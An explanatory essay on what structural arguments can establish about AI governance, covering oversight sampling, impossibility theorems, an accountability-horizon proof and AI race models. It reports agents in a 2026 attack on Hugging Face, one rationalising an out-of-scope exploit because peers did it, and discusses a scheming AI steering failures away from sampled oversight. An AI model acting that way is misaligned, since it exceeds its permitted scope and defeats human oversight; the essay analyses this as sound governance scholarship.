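# What structural arguments can establish about AI governance, and how they can be tested

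## What is a structural argument about AI governance?

AI governance means the laws, institutions and working habits through which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence, and the young research field that studies those decisions. Researchers can answer some of the field's questions by measurement, such as how many companies publish a safety policy or how many engineers a regulator employs. Other questions concern arrangements that nobody has tried yet, such as whether a treaty on advanced AI between rival states would hold, or whether a handful of people can supervise millions of machine decisions. Nobody has long-run data on these arrangements, so people who need an answer now have to reason from incentives, numbers and logic.

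A structural argument derives its conclusion from how a system is arranged, not from the particular people or events in it. One example is "A company that spends more on safety than its rivals falls behind, so companies will spend little." An argument that depends on a particular person would be "The head of this company doesn't care about safety, so it will spend little." If the conclusion would still hold under a new chief executive, it rests on the structure. Being structural doesn't make an argument better. Some customers pay extra for safety, for example, so a company that spends more on it may not fall behind. Researchers study how far competition reduces safety using race models, in which developers trade safety against the chance of being first.

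Many structural arguments about the future are also non-empirical, meaning that their support comes from reasoning rather than new observation. But a structural argument can use new data, as when a historian searches the archives of old arms treaties and finds that the ones without inspections broke down.

### Where the word comes from

Social scientists have long contrasted "structure" with "agency", the choices of particular people. In the study of international politics, the best-known account of structure comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. According to Donnelly's *The Tripartite Conception of Structure* (2023), Waltz defined a political structure by its ordering principle (whether there is an authority above the members), its functional differentiation (whether the members do different jobs) and its distribution of capabilities (roughly, who has how much power).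 The list leaves out presidents, ideologies and national characters. Donnelly says his discipline still largely takes this scheme for granted, but argues that it is neither an accurate nor a fruitful way to depict political structures.

Waltz argued that structure influences states without dictating what they do. "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states," he wrote in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), where he was explaining a failed prediction. Realists, the school he belonged to, had predicted that NATO would end with the Cold War, since an alliance against the Soviet Union would have no purpose once the Soviet Union was gone. NATO took in new members instead. Waltz attributed the error to an underestimate of "America's folly" and concluded that a state stronger than all the others can ignore structural pressure, at least in the short run. That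 explanation is reasonable, but a theorist who can attribute every failed prediction to folly never has to revise the theory.

The term "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk with Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses it unethically (faking video for political disruption, for example), and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this sorting draws attention to the last step before the harm. Preventing misuse then means changing a bad actor's motives or access, and preventing an accident means making an engineer more careful or competent. They argued that in many situations, changing any single agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why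 the slope got so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples run in two directions. In one, technology changes the structure. On a prominent reading of the First World War, the interlocking timetables of Europe's railways forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered. AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in a similar way if better tracking of submarines and missiles made states fear for their ability to strike back, and the resulting war need not involve any AI.

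In the other direction, structure changes what people do with the technology. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a person after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had switched it off because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad next to the competition and felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. This case is messier than the avalanche because changing a few agents could have saved a life. More stubborn engineers might have left the brake on, though the next team would still have faced the same pressure.

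Later writers turned the perspective into a category. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The Uber crash probably doesn't meet that definition. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a category of risks where structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries and overlap with misuse and accident.

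A structural risk is a kind of harm, but a structural argument is a kind of reasoning and can also reach a favourable conclusion, such as "this agreement will hold because nobody gains by leaving it". *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI systems that act on their own, describes the structural risks of such systems as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. That assessment, as of March 2026, is about harms and leaves open whether the arguments that predict them are sound, but it explains why the debate relies so heavily on arguments.

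### Why a proof needs a fact

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The encyclopedia gives the example of an argument that every toaster is made of gold, that anything made of gold is a time machine, and that every toaster is therefore a time machine. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

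A similar argument about governance sounds more plausible: every regulator with fewer staff than the industry it regulates fails; AI regulators have fewer staff than the AI industry; therefore AI regulators fail. This argument is valid, like the one about toasters, but unsound because its first premise is false. Food regulators have always had fewer staff than the food industry, and some of them do well. The conclusion may still be true, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of unsound arguments in general, so refuting the argument does not show that AI regulators will succeed.

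Models work in the same way. A model is a simplified description of a situation, with assumptions precise enough that results follow by proof or calculation. These results are certain within the model, but applying them to the real world requires a bridge premise, which states that the world satisfies the model's assumptions or comes close enough.

Could a clever enough theorist do without one? No, and the reason takes only a few lines. A necessary truth could not have been false (the theorems of arithmetic are the usual example). A contingent truth could have been (NATO took in new members). Write □ for "it is necessary that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the following as a basic principle, the distribution axiom:

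□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

In a valid argument whose premises are all necessary truths, we can join the premises into one statement A and call the conclusion B. A is necessary because each premise is (□A), and the step from A to B is necessary because the argument is valid (□(A → B)). The axiom then gives □B, so whatever follows from necessary truths alone is itself necessary. "This treaty will collapse within ten years" could turn out true or false, so it can't follow from theorems alone. An argument for it needs at least one contingent premise about the world, which the bridge premise supplies.

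Albert Einstein made the point about geometry in his 1921 lecture *Geometry and Experience*, where he said of the propositions of mathematics that "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". He credited the axiomatic method with separating the logical form of mathematics from its content. As pure form, the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through two points contains no information about rays of light. Once a physicist adds the claim that rays of light behave like the lines in the axiom, it does contain such information, and a measurement can contradict it.

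"If A, then necessarily B" can mean that the link between A and B is necessary, or that B itself becomes necessary once A is true, an ambiguity the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. A proof establishes that the link is necessary. Suppose someone proves that companies must cut spending on safety under five stated conditions. The cut is then exactly as avoidable as the conditions are, and calling it "inevitable" skips the question of whether anyone can change one of them.

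Contrary to a common complaint, armchair reasoning can therefore tell us something about the world. An argument has empirical content if its premises could conflict with the facts, whether or not anyone gathered new data to make it. For example, the following argument took no research. States cannot see what happens inside each other's data centres; a state that cannot check on a rival will suspect it of cheating; so a treaty that limits the training of AI systems will come under strain. A workable inspection method would make the first premise false. Calling the argument "just logic" does not make it safe from the facts, because it makes claims about how states behave and what will happen to a treaty.

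### An overseer who reads one decision in a thousand

Suppose a bank's software makes a million loan decisions a day, and one human overseer can read a thousand of them. Then at least 999,000 decisions, or 99.9%, go unread each day. This follows from the two numbers, whatever the overseer's attitude.

It doesn't follow that human oversight of this system fails. Suppose the software has a fault that makes it misread foreign addresses and refuse the applicant. The fault affects 0.5% of decisions, and the overseer reads a random thousand. The chance that any one of them is free of the fault is 0.995, so the chance that all thousand are is 0.995^1000, or about 0.0067. The first day's sample therefore has about a 99.3% chance of containing at least one instance of the fault, and on average it will contain five.

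The result depends heavily on how common the fault is:

| Share of decisions with the fault | Faulty decisions a day | Chance that the day's sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 0.1% |

If a fault affects one decision in ten thousand, the chance of catching it rises to about 95% after thirty days of sampling, but sampling is almost useless for catching a single disastrous decision.

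So the optimistic argument is valid as well, and it has bridge premises of its own:

1. The log contains every decision, and the overseer draws from all of it at random. An overseer who reads the first thousand of the morning will never see a fault that appears only at night.
2. Nobody, the software included, can steer faulty decisions away from the sample.
3. The fault really does affect 0.5% of decisions.
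4. The overseer recognises the fault on seeing it.
5. Someone can correct the software before the damage is done.
6. "Oversight" means finding out that the fault exists. If it means stopping every wrong refusal, then it has failed already, because about 4,995 of the 5,000 went out unread.

The fourth is the most doubtful. If the overseer recognizes a faulty decision only half the time, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 92%. If the overseer recognizes only one in ten, it falls to about 39%. Both figures also assume that the misses are independent. If the software is slightly biased against applicants from one district, and each refusal looks reasonable on its own, the overseer will miss all of them, even after reading all million decisions one by one.

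The pessimist can appeal to a more general principle from cybernetics, Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which whoever wants to keep control needs enough capacity to counteract the disturbances that the environment produces. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds part of its account of control on this law. It gives the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which cannot keep a room comfortable however strong the heating is. The analogy holds for timing, since an overseer who reports once a day will be too late to stop a fault that does its damage within an hour.

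An overseer who can read only a thousand of a million decisions does not necessarily lack variety in Ashby's sense. The overseer's responses have to match the range of disturbances, and five thousand refusals caused by one misread address field are one disturbance with one remedy. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will actually do in operation, and the second is the relevant measure of an overseer. Someone who could read a thousand decisions but reads only two hundred has about a 63% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.5% of decisions, rather than a 99.3% chance.

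### What kind of conclusion is it?

The overseer example has already led to several different kinds of conclusion. This list orders them by how much each commits its author to claiming about the actual world, from least to most.

1. Possible. An overseer who reads a thousand decisions in a million can miss a fault. One consistent story is enough to establish this, and it refutes only someone who claimed that it could never happen.
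2. Impossible under stated conditions. One reader with this limit cannot read everything. The way out is to change a condition: hire 999 more readers, or slow the software down.
3. Necessary if conditions hold. If the two numbers are right, at least 99.9% of decisions go unread. In logic this has the same form as the entry above it ("A and B cannot both hold" is the same claim as "if A, then not B"), but people use it differently, to predict a feature of a system and not to rule out a design.
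4. Tendency. As the number of decisions grows and the staff doesn't, managers will feel pressure to accept shallower checks. Other forces may cancel the pressure out. Waltz's shaping and shoving belongs here.
5. Probability. The sample contains the fault with a probability of 99.3%. This needs actual numbers, and for most questions about treaties or institutions nobody has the equivalent of the 0.5%.
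6. Date. The overseer will find the fault by Friday. Now one also needs to know when the fault appeared, and whether the overseer is at work this week.

The closer a conclusion comes to a dated forecast, the more bridge premises it needs, and it is easy to prove one kind of conclusion and then talk as if one had proved another. For example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work as saying that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and left it at a disadvantage in speed. This states a necessary condition, though it is easily heard as a forecast of an arms race. Two rivals who both followed Work's rule, and could each see that the other was following it, would never start. To predict a race, one has to add that somebody will move first or that each side will wrongly believe the other has. Both premises are plausible, but they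 are empirical claims that need their own support.

Dates are the hardest thing for a structural argument to predict, and Waltz admitted this about his own theory. He held that other states would eventually build up a counterweight to American power, but said his theory could not be used to predict when, because it deals with the pressures on governments and not with how governments respond. He cited a colleague, William Wohlforth, who also thought the balance would return but expected it to take a long time. Even if both were right about the structure, a defence planner reading them in 2000 would not have known whether to prepare for five years of American dominance or fifty.

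## Can it be proved that some forms of AI governance are impossible?

An impossibility theorem proves that no arrangement can satisfy a given set of conditions together. The result holds at any date, so it doesn't depend on predicting when something will happen. Some of these theorems apply to AI governance. For example, no regulator will ever have a program that correctly judges the safety of every possible program. But a theorem constrains an institution only if the institution has to meet all of the theorem's conditions. Two broader claims are that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what networks of AI agents do, and that safe AI is too rare to find. Both depend on conditions that real institutions and engineers can often drop.

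### Arrow's theorem and a committee of three

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility theorem in 1951. It concerns rules that turn the rankings of individual voters into one ranking for the group. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies when there are at least three options and at least two voters, and it has five conditions:

1. The rule works for every combination of rankings the voters might have.
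2. The group's ranking is consistent: if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
3. If every voter prefers A to B, so does the group.
4. How the group ranks A against B depends only on how the voters rank A against B.
5. No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. Suppose a committee has to choose between banning a kind of AI system, licensing it and leaving it free. Ann ranks the options ban, license, free; Ben ranks them license, free, ban; and Cara ranks them free, ban, license. If they vote on two options at a time, the ban beats licensing (Ann and Cara), licensing beats freedom (Ann and Ben), and freedom beats the ban (Ben and Cara). The majority's preferences form a cycle, which breaks the second condition.

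Other rules fail as well, and the proof uses this same pattern of preferences. A group of voters is decisive if the committee always adopts any preference they all share. Suppose Ann and Ben are decisive together. Both prefer licensing to freedom, so the committee does too. If the committee also ranks the ban above freedom, it sides with Ann against the other two. If it doesn't, it must rank licensing above the ban, since it already ranks licensing above freedom, and so it sides with Ben against the other two. Either way, one person has prevailed alone on one pair of options. The fourth condition means that this result doesn't depend on anyone's view of the third option, and a short argument extends it to every pair. The same step shrinks any decisive group, starting with the whole committee, until only one person, a dictator, remains.

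Cara's ranking is unusual because, on a line from strictest to loosest (ban, license, free), she prefers both ends to the middle. Preferences are single-peaked if every voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Another economist, Duncan Black, showed in 1948 that majority voting works when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences. If Cara's second choice were licensing, for instance, licensing would beat both other options, freedom would beat the ban, and the circle would disappear.

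This doesn't contradict Arrow's proof, because Black's voters don't meet its first condition. Whether a real committee resembles them is an empirical question, and a member who thinks that licences only protect big companies might honestly share Cara's ranking. Even without Black's restriction, circles may be uncommon. Three voters can each rank three options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and majority voting goes in a circle in only 12 of them. Arrow proved that every rule has some combination it can't handle, but his proof doesn't establish how often a committee will meet one.

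### What Rice's theorem leaves open

No software can correctly tell a regulator, for every AI system, whether the system is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. For any property of what a program computes, if some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

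This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. If someone had a perfect checker for the property "never leaks customer data", they could use it to find out whether any program P stops. They would write a second program that runs P in isolation and leaks the data once P has finished. The second program leaks data if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable, and therefore it cannot exist.

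*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to AI and concludes that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary model satisfies a given test of alignment (roughly, whether it does what people intend). This doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and a regulator can refuse a licence in those cases. The regulator can also ask for a proof about one particular program. Suppose the last step of a bank's loan software rejects every loan above $50,000. Reading that step is enough to prove that the software never approves a larger loan, however obscure the neural network before it. Researchers completed a much harder proof in 2009, a machine-checked one that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They had to assume that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly,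 so this proof needed bridge premises as well.

Melo and colleagues draw the same lesson and propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations, each proven to have the desired property, and requiring that the system always stops after finitely many steps. This helps only if the property still holds when the operations are combined. For example, an operation that releases a customer's street and another that releases the house number may each be harmless alone, but together they reveal the address.

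All of this also assumes that someone can write down the property, which is easy for a cap on loans but not for fairness to applicants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values don't define a single fixed target because they conflict, vary between groups and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. That seems right for values in general, and it may be a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem to enforcing many of the rules a regulator would want.

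### The accountability horizon

If checking a system in advance has limits, a government could concentrate on holding somebody responsible afterwards. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that this has a limit too. They say that every accountability framework, from Roman law to the EU's AI Act, assumes that for any consequential outcome, at least one identifiable agent was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear meaningful responsibility. They call this the "Localisability Assumption" and claim that sufficiently autonomous AI agents break it by mathematical necessity.

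The model represents people and AI agents in a diagram whose arrows show who influences whom. The theorem applies only if some arrows form a loop that contains both a human and an AI, as when a trader reacts to a program that reacts to the trader. Each AI agent in such a loop gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that fall outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains when we know the supervisor's beliefs. Multiplying the two scores gives the agent's compound autonomy, so an agent that scores 0.8 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.64.

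Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for a legitimate division of responsibility:

1. Attributability: only agents who causally affected the outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Foreseeability: an agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome, given the agent's own action and knowledge.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one agent bears more than a negligible share.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

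Write a for the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in these loops, and n for the number of agents in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the agents in that loop, so by the first condition only those n agents can bear responsibility. They also argue that none of the n can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because each would have to predict an agent that is partly unpredictable. No share can then exceed 1 − a, and all the shares together come to at most n(1 − a). Completeness requires 1, so no legitimate division exists if

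n(1 − a) < 1, or equivalently a > 1 − 1/n

The value 1 − 1/n is the accountability horizon. Tibebu and Shemtaga work it out for invented examples:

| System | Agents in smallest mixed loop | Lowest compound autonomy | Horizon | Upper limit on total shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital decision support | 3 | 0.175 | 0.667 | 2.475 |
| Financial trading | 3 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 1.137 |
| The same trading system, more autonomous | 3 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.900 |
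| Legislative office where officials review all AI output | no loop | n/a | none | no limit from the theorem |

In the third system, a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a trilemma in which an organisation can have only two of high autonomy, responsibility that follows causation and foresight, and responsibility that somebody bears in full. It must therefore leave some responsibility unassigned, name an overseer who answers for things he neither caused nor foresaw, or make its agents less autonomous.

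They add that transparency and audits cannot restore accountability "at a fixed autonomy level". The claim depends largely on that qualification, because under their definitions a tool that lets supervisors see what an agent believes lowers the agent's epistemic autonomy. If that score fell by a tenth for every agent in the third system, the lowest compound autonomy would drop from 0.700 to 0.630, and by their account a legitimate division would be possible again.

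### Does the accountability proof hold?

The algebra is correct, but the conditions conflict even without AI. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does kill someone. The second condition caps the driver's share of responsibility at 0.001. Nobody else is to blame, so the fourth condition requires the driver's share to be 1. By this standard, accountability is impossible even for a lone human driver, yet courts regularly convict drunk drivers. A court typically asks whether a reasonable person would have anticipated this kind of harm, and an improbable harm can easily meet that test.

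The same example undermines the other half of the result, that a legitimate division always exists below the horizon. The proof of that half assumes that the probabilities the agents foresee add up to at least 1, which is false for most accidents.

The step that limits foresight to 1 − a also has a gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that an agent has little information about the outcome, and infer that the agent must assign it a low probability. But if a loan program refuses 99% of applicants, anyone who knows that figure can predict a refusal with 99% confidence without knowing how the program decides. An intermediate formula in their appendix includes this base rate, but the final bound omits it.

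The claim that some outcomes depend only on the loop fails in the paper's own hospital example. The AI system that allocates resources is outside the loop formed by the physician and the treatment recommender, but it feeds into the recommender and so affects what the loop does. The manager who bought the system might also affect it. If agents outside the loop can affect the outcome, more than n agents can share responsibility for it.

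Even if the proof were sound, it would not refute the Localisability Assumption, because the contradiction comes from the first, second and fourth conditions and the assumption is closest to the third. In the more autonomous trading system, each of the three agents could still bear up to 30% of the responsibility, which most people would call meaningful.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call their result more conditional than Arrow's because it holds within a specific formal model. They tested it on 3,000 randomly generated collectives and found no exceptions, but they calculated the missing responsibility with the theorem's own formula, so the test could hardly have found any. They acknowledge that it checks only internal consistency, and that checking the model against real systems would require measuring how autonomous deployed AI agents are.

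Suppose somebody repaired the proof. A trading firm that wanted to apply it would still need several bridge premises:

- Someone can measure autonomy accurately. The trading system in the second row sits 0.046 below the horizon. By Tibebu and Shemtaga's own error formula, an error of 0.023 in each score could hide which side it is on.
- The diagram of who influences whom stays fixed during the period under study.
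- The feedback settles down. The theorem excludes systems whose feedback doesn't, and a market crash in which programs keep reacting to each other's sales may be one of those.
- The firm has to divide responsibility among individuals, in shares that foresight limits.

The last is the most doubtful, because the law often doesn't work that way. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having foreseen it. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this doctrine as a precedent for spreading accountability, and accept that the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Victims already sue companies, which are groups of this kind.

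### Are safe systems too rare to find and too hard to check?

A more drastic argument is that training will never produce a safe AI system. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so one can picture every possible network as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The premise is that the safe networks have measure zero in this space. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line across a square has zero area, so a random dart will almost surely miss it, and training supposedly misses the safe networks in the same way.

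But training doesn't pick parameters at random, so it can reach a set of safe networks even if that set has zero area. For example, suppose a toy network has two parameters, x and y, and is safe only if they are equal. The safe networks form a line, which has zero area. Gradient descent on the penalty (x − y)² moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the penalty. If x starts at 3 and y at 1, the penalty's slopes in x and y are 4 and −4. With a step size of 1/4, x falls by 1 and y rises by 1, so both become 2. With this step size, training lands exactly on the line from every starting point.

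A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of digits, so it can represent only finitely many networks. Any finite set of points has measure zero. Training can therefore easily reach a set of measure zero, since every network that anyone has ever trained belongs to one.

The argument that a set is unreachable because it has measure zero needs a further premise, that training paths avoid such sets. This is plausible for a path chosen without regard to the set, but when training aims at the set, whether the path avoids it is what is in dispute. A machine-checked proof would confirm that the conclusion follows from this premise, but it would not make the premise more credible.

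It is also doubtful that safe networks have measure zero. Suppose a network counts as safe if it fails less than once in a million uses, and its failure rate changes smoothly with its parameters. A network with half that failure rate stays safe under any small enough change to its parameters, so it is surrounded by a ball of safe networks, which has positive volume. This doesn't make safe training easy, because the toy penalty measured exactly what mattered, and nobody has a penalty like that for the safety of a powerful AI system.

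The companion claim, that safety is too hard to check, has a better proof. Großmann cites Yao (2025), who identified settings in which checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, an input that makes the system misbehave proves that the system is unsafe. A problem is coNP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases.

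The standard proof of this starts from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that takes values for the variables as input. The system acts safely if those values make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true. A fast way to check all such systems would therefore also be a fast way to recognise formulas that are always true, which is a known coNP-complete problem.

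With 300 true-or-false variables there are about 2 × 10^90 possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to try. But the formula "the first variable is true or it is false" is always true however many other variables there are, so the system built from it is easy to verify. The hardness result means that no fast method works on all cases, though a particular system may still be easy to verify. Großmann, who believes that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use, concedes that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. He also notes that model checking, a standard method of checking systems against a specification, solves a problem in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Chip designers have nevertheless used model checking for decades.

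The proof also depends on demanding near-perfection. It still works if the checker is allowed to miss some failures, but only if those failures affect fewer than one input in 2^m. A regulator who accepts any failure rate below one in a million can test a random sample, as the bank's overseer did. About three million random tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

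Defenders of the worst-case view reply that a capable AI system pursuing its own goal will look for the rare situations in which the safeguards fail. Its inputs are then no longer random, and the worst case becomes common. This is a serious objection to sampling, and recent events give it some support. Großmann quotes from an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

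The reply doesn't show that every system is difficult to verify. A hard limit on what the bank's software can pay out is as easy to check when the software is scheming as when it isn't, provided the software can't alter the limit. But developers don't design today's large neural networks to be easy to verify, and Großmann cites work showing that checking even simple properties of common networks is hard in the worst case. Regulators should therefore take the pessimists' argument seriously for these networks.

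### Reading a theorem as a design rule

A theorem that rules out meeting three conditions together also shows a designer where the choices are. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no method of certifying AI systems can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), general (it covers every possible input) and tractable (it runs in a reasonable time, in the technical sense of polynomial time). Any two of the three are achievable, so a regulator has three options:

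- Give up generality, and certify a medical system only for reading chest X-rays from certain machines. Somebody then has to make sure that hospitals use it for nothing else.
- Give up tractability, and pay for very long computations. This may be affordable for a small controller in a power station, but is out of the question for a large language model.
- Give up soundness, and rely on tests that will sometimes pass a bad system. The regulator then needs inspections and a way to recall the system.

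The regulator can't determine from the theorem which of these is best, because that depends on how much harm a wrong certificate would do. For a film recommender, the harm would be small.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), turns this way of reading into a method. Each of its sixteen results comes with a computable boundary, a penalty for crossing it and a rule for designers. One result concerns AI systems that answer questions in several stages, such as searching for documents and then writing an answer from them. No single score is enough to identify which stage went wrong, and the designer needs at least as many independent measures as there are stages. Guo notes that design rules don't automatically combine. Of six pairings between areas of the thesis, one has a proof, one ran into an obstruction and four remain open.

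Some results that people describe as impossibilities are closer to lower bounds on the effort a task requires. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi studies how much communication humans and AI agents need to reach approximate agreement on a set of objectives. Once there are enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power avoids a certain overhead. A standards body could respond by agreeing on a short list of objectives first and accepting that a longer list takes more communication.

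A design rule is only as good as the model it comes from, so Guo is too generous in concluding that every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's formula, for example, the horizon rises with the size of the smallest loop, from 0.667 for three agents to 0.9 for ten. The firm could therefore bring the more autonomous trading system, at 0.700, back below the horizon by adding seven clerks to the loop who forward messages without reading them. On paper, each clerk could then take a share of the responsibility, but a client who lost money would be no closer to finding someone who could explain the trade.

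## What does a model of an AI race show about real competition?

People usually cite race models to argue that competition erodes safety. Changing one assumption in such a model can reverse its result, so it matters which assumptions real companies meet.

Many race models build on the prisoner's dilemma, a game from the early Cold War in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. An AI version has two labs, each of which can be careful or hurry:

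| | Lab B is careful | Lab B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A hurries | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 2 by hurrying and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hurry and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice.

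The table leaves out the danger that makes people worry about AI races. Suppose the numbers are profits in billions of dollars, and that if one or both labs hurry, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that wipes out both labs' profits. A lab that hurries alone then earns 2.4 on average instead of 4, so it does better to be careful if its rival is careful. If its rival hurries, hurrying is still better (1.2 against 0.6). Mutual care and mutual haste are therefore both equilibria, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Mutual care becomes an equilibrium when the risk reaches 25%, where hurrying alone earns 3, the same as mutual care. If the chance of disaster is 75% when both labs hurry and still 40% when only one does, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

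Calling AI development a race doesn't establish which game the labs are playing, because with the same profits they face a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 20% but not at 40%.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less competitive. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

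A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose two teams compete with µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both have chosen safety level s, and one considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε, and winning is worth s more than losing, so its expected payoff rises by εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal at s = 1/2, so each team accepts a 50% chance of disaster if it wins. Each team's expected payoff is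 then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen total safety.

For any number of teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
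|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. More knowledge also makes it more dangerous, which is surprising. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, so it drops most of its precautions. When all the teams know each other's strength, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a close race is dangerous. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would work. Labs that compare their systems on public tests have probably moved some way since then towards knowing each other's strength.

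Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble in this setting, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These results depend heavily on enmity, and e = 1 is an extreme value. If the disaster would kill the team along with everyone else, e = 1 means that its members consider losing to another team as bad as dying. Some people may feel that way about losing to a hostile state, but few would about losing to a rival company. Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, but leaves a risk of about 40% or more for teams that know something about them.

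### What survives when the assumptions change

The teams in this model choose once, and real labs choose again every month. Repetition can rescue restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two labs in the first table play repeatedly, and each hurries for ever after once the other has hurried. A lab that breaks the peace gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If p is the chance of another round, staying careful pays as long as

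3/(1 − p) ≥ 4 + 2p/(1 − p), or equivalently p ≥ 1/2

Two labs that expect to keep interacting can therefore deter each other from hurrying. But hurrying in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition doesn't guarantee restraint.

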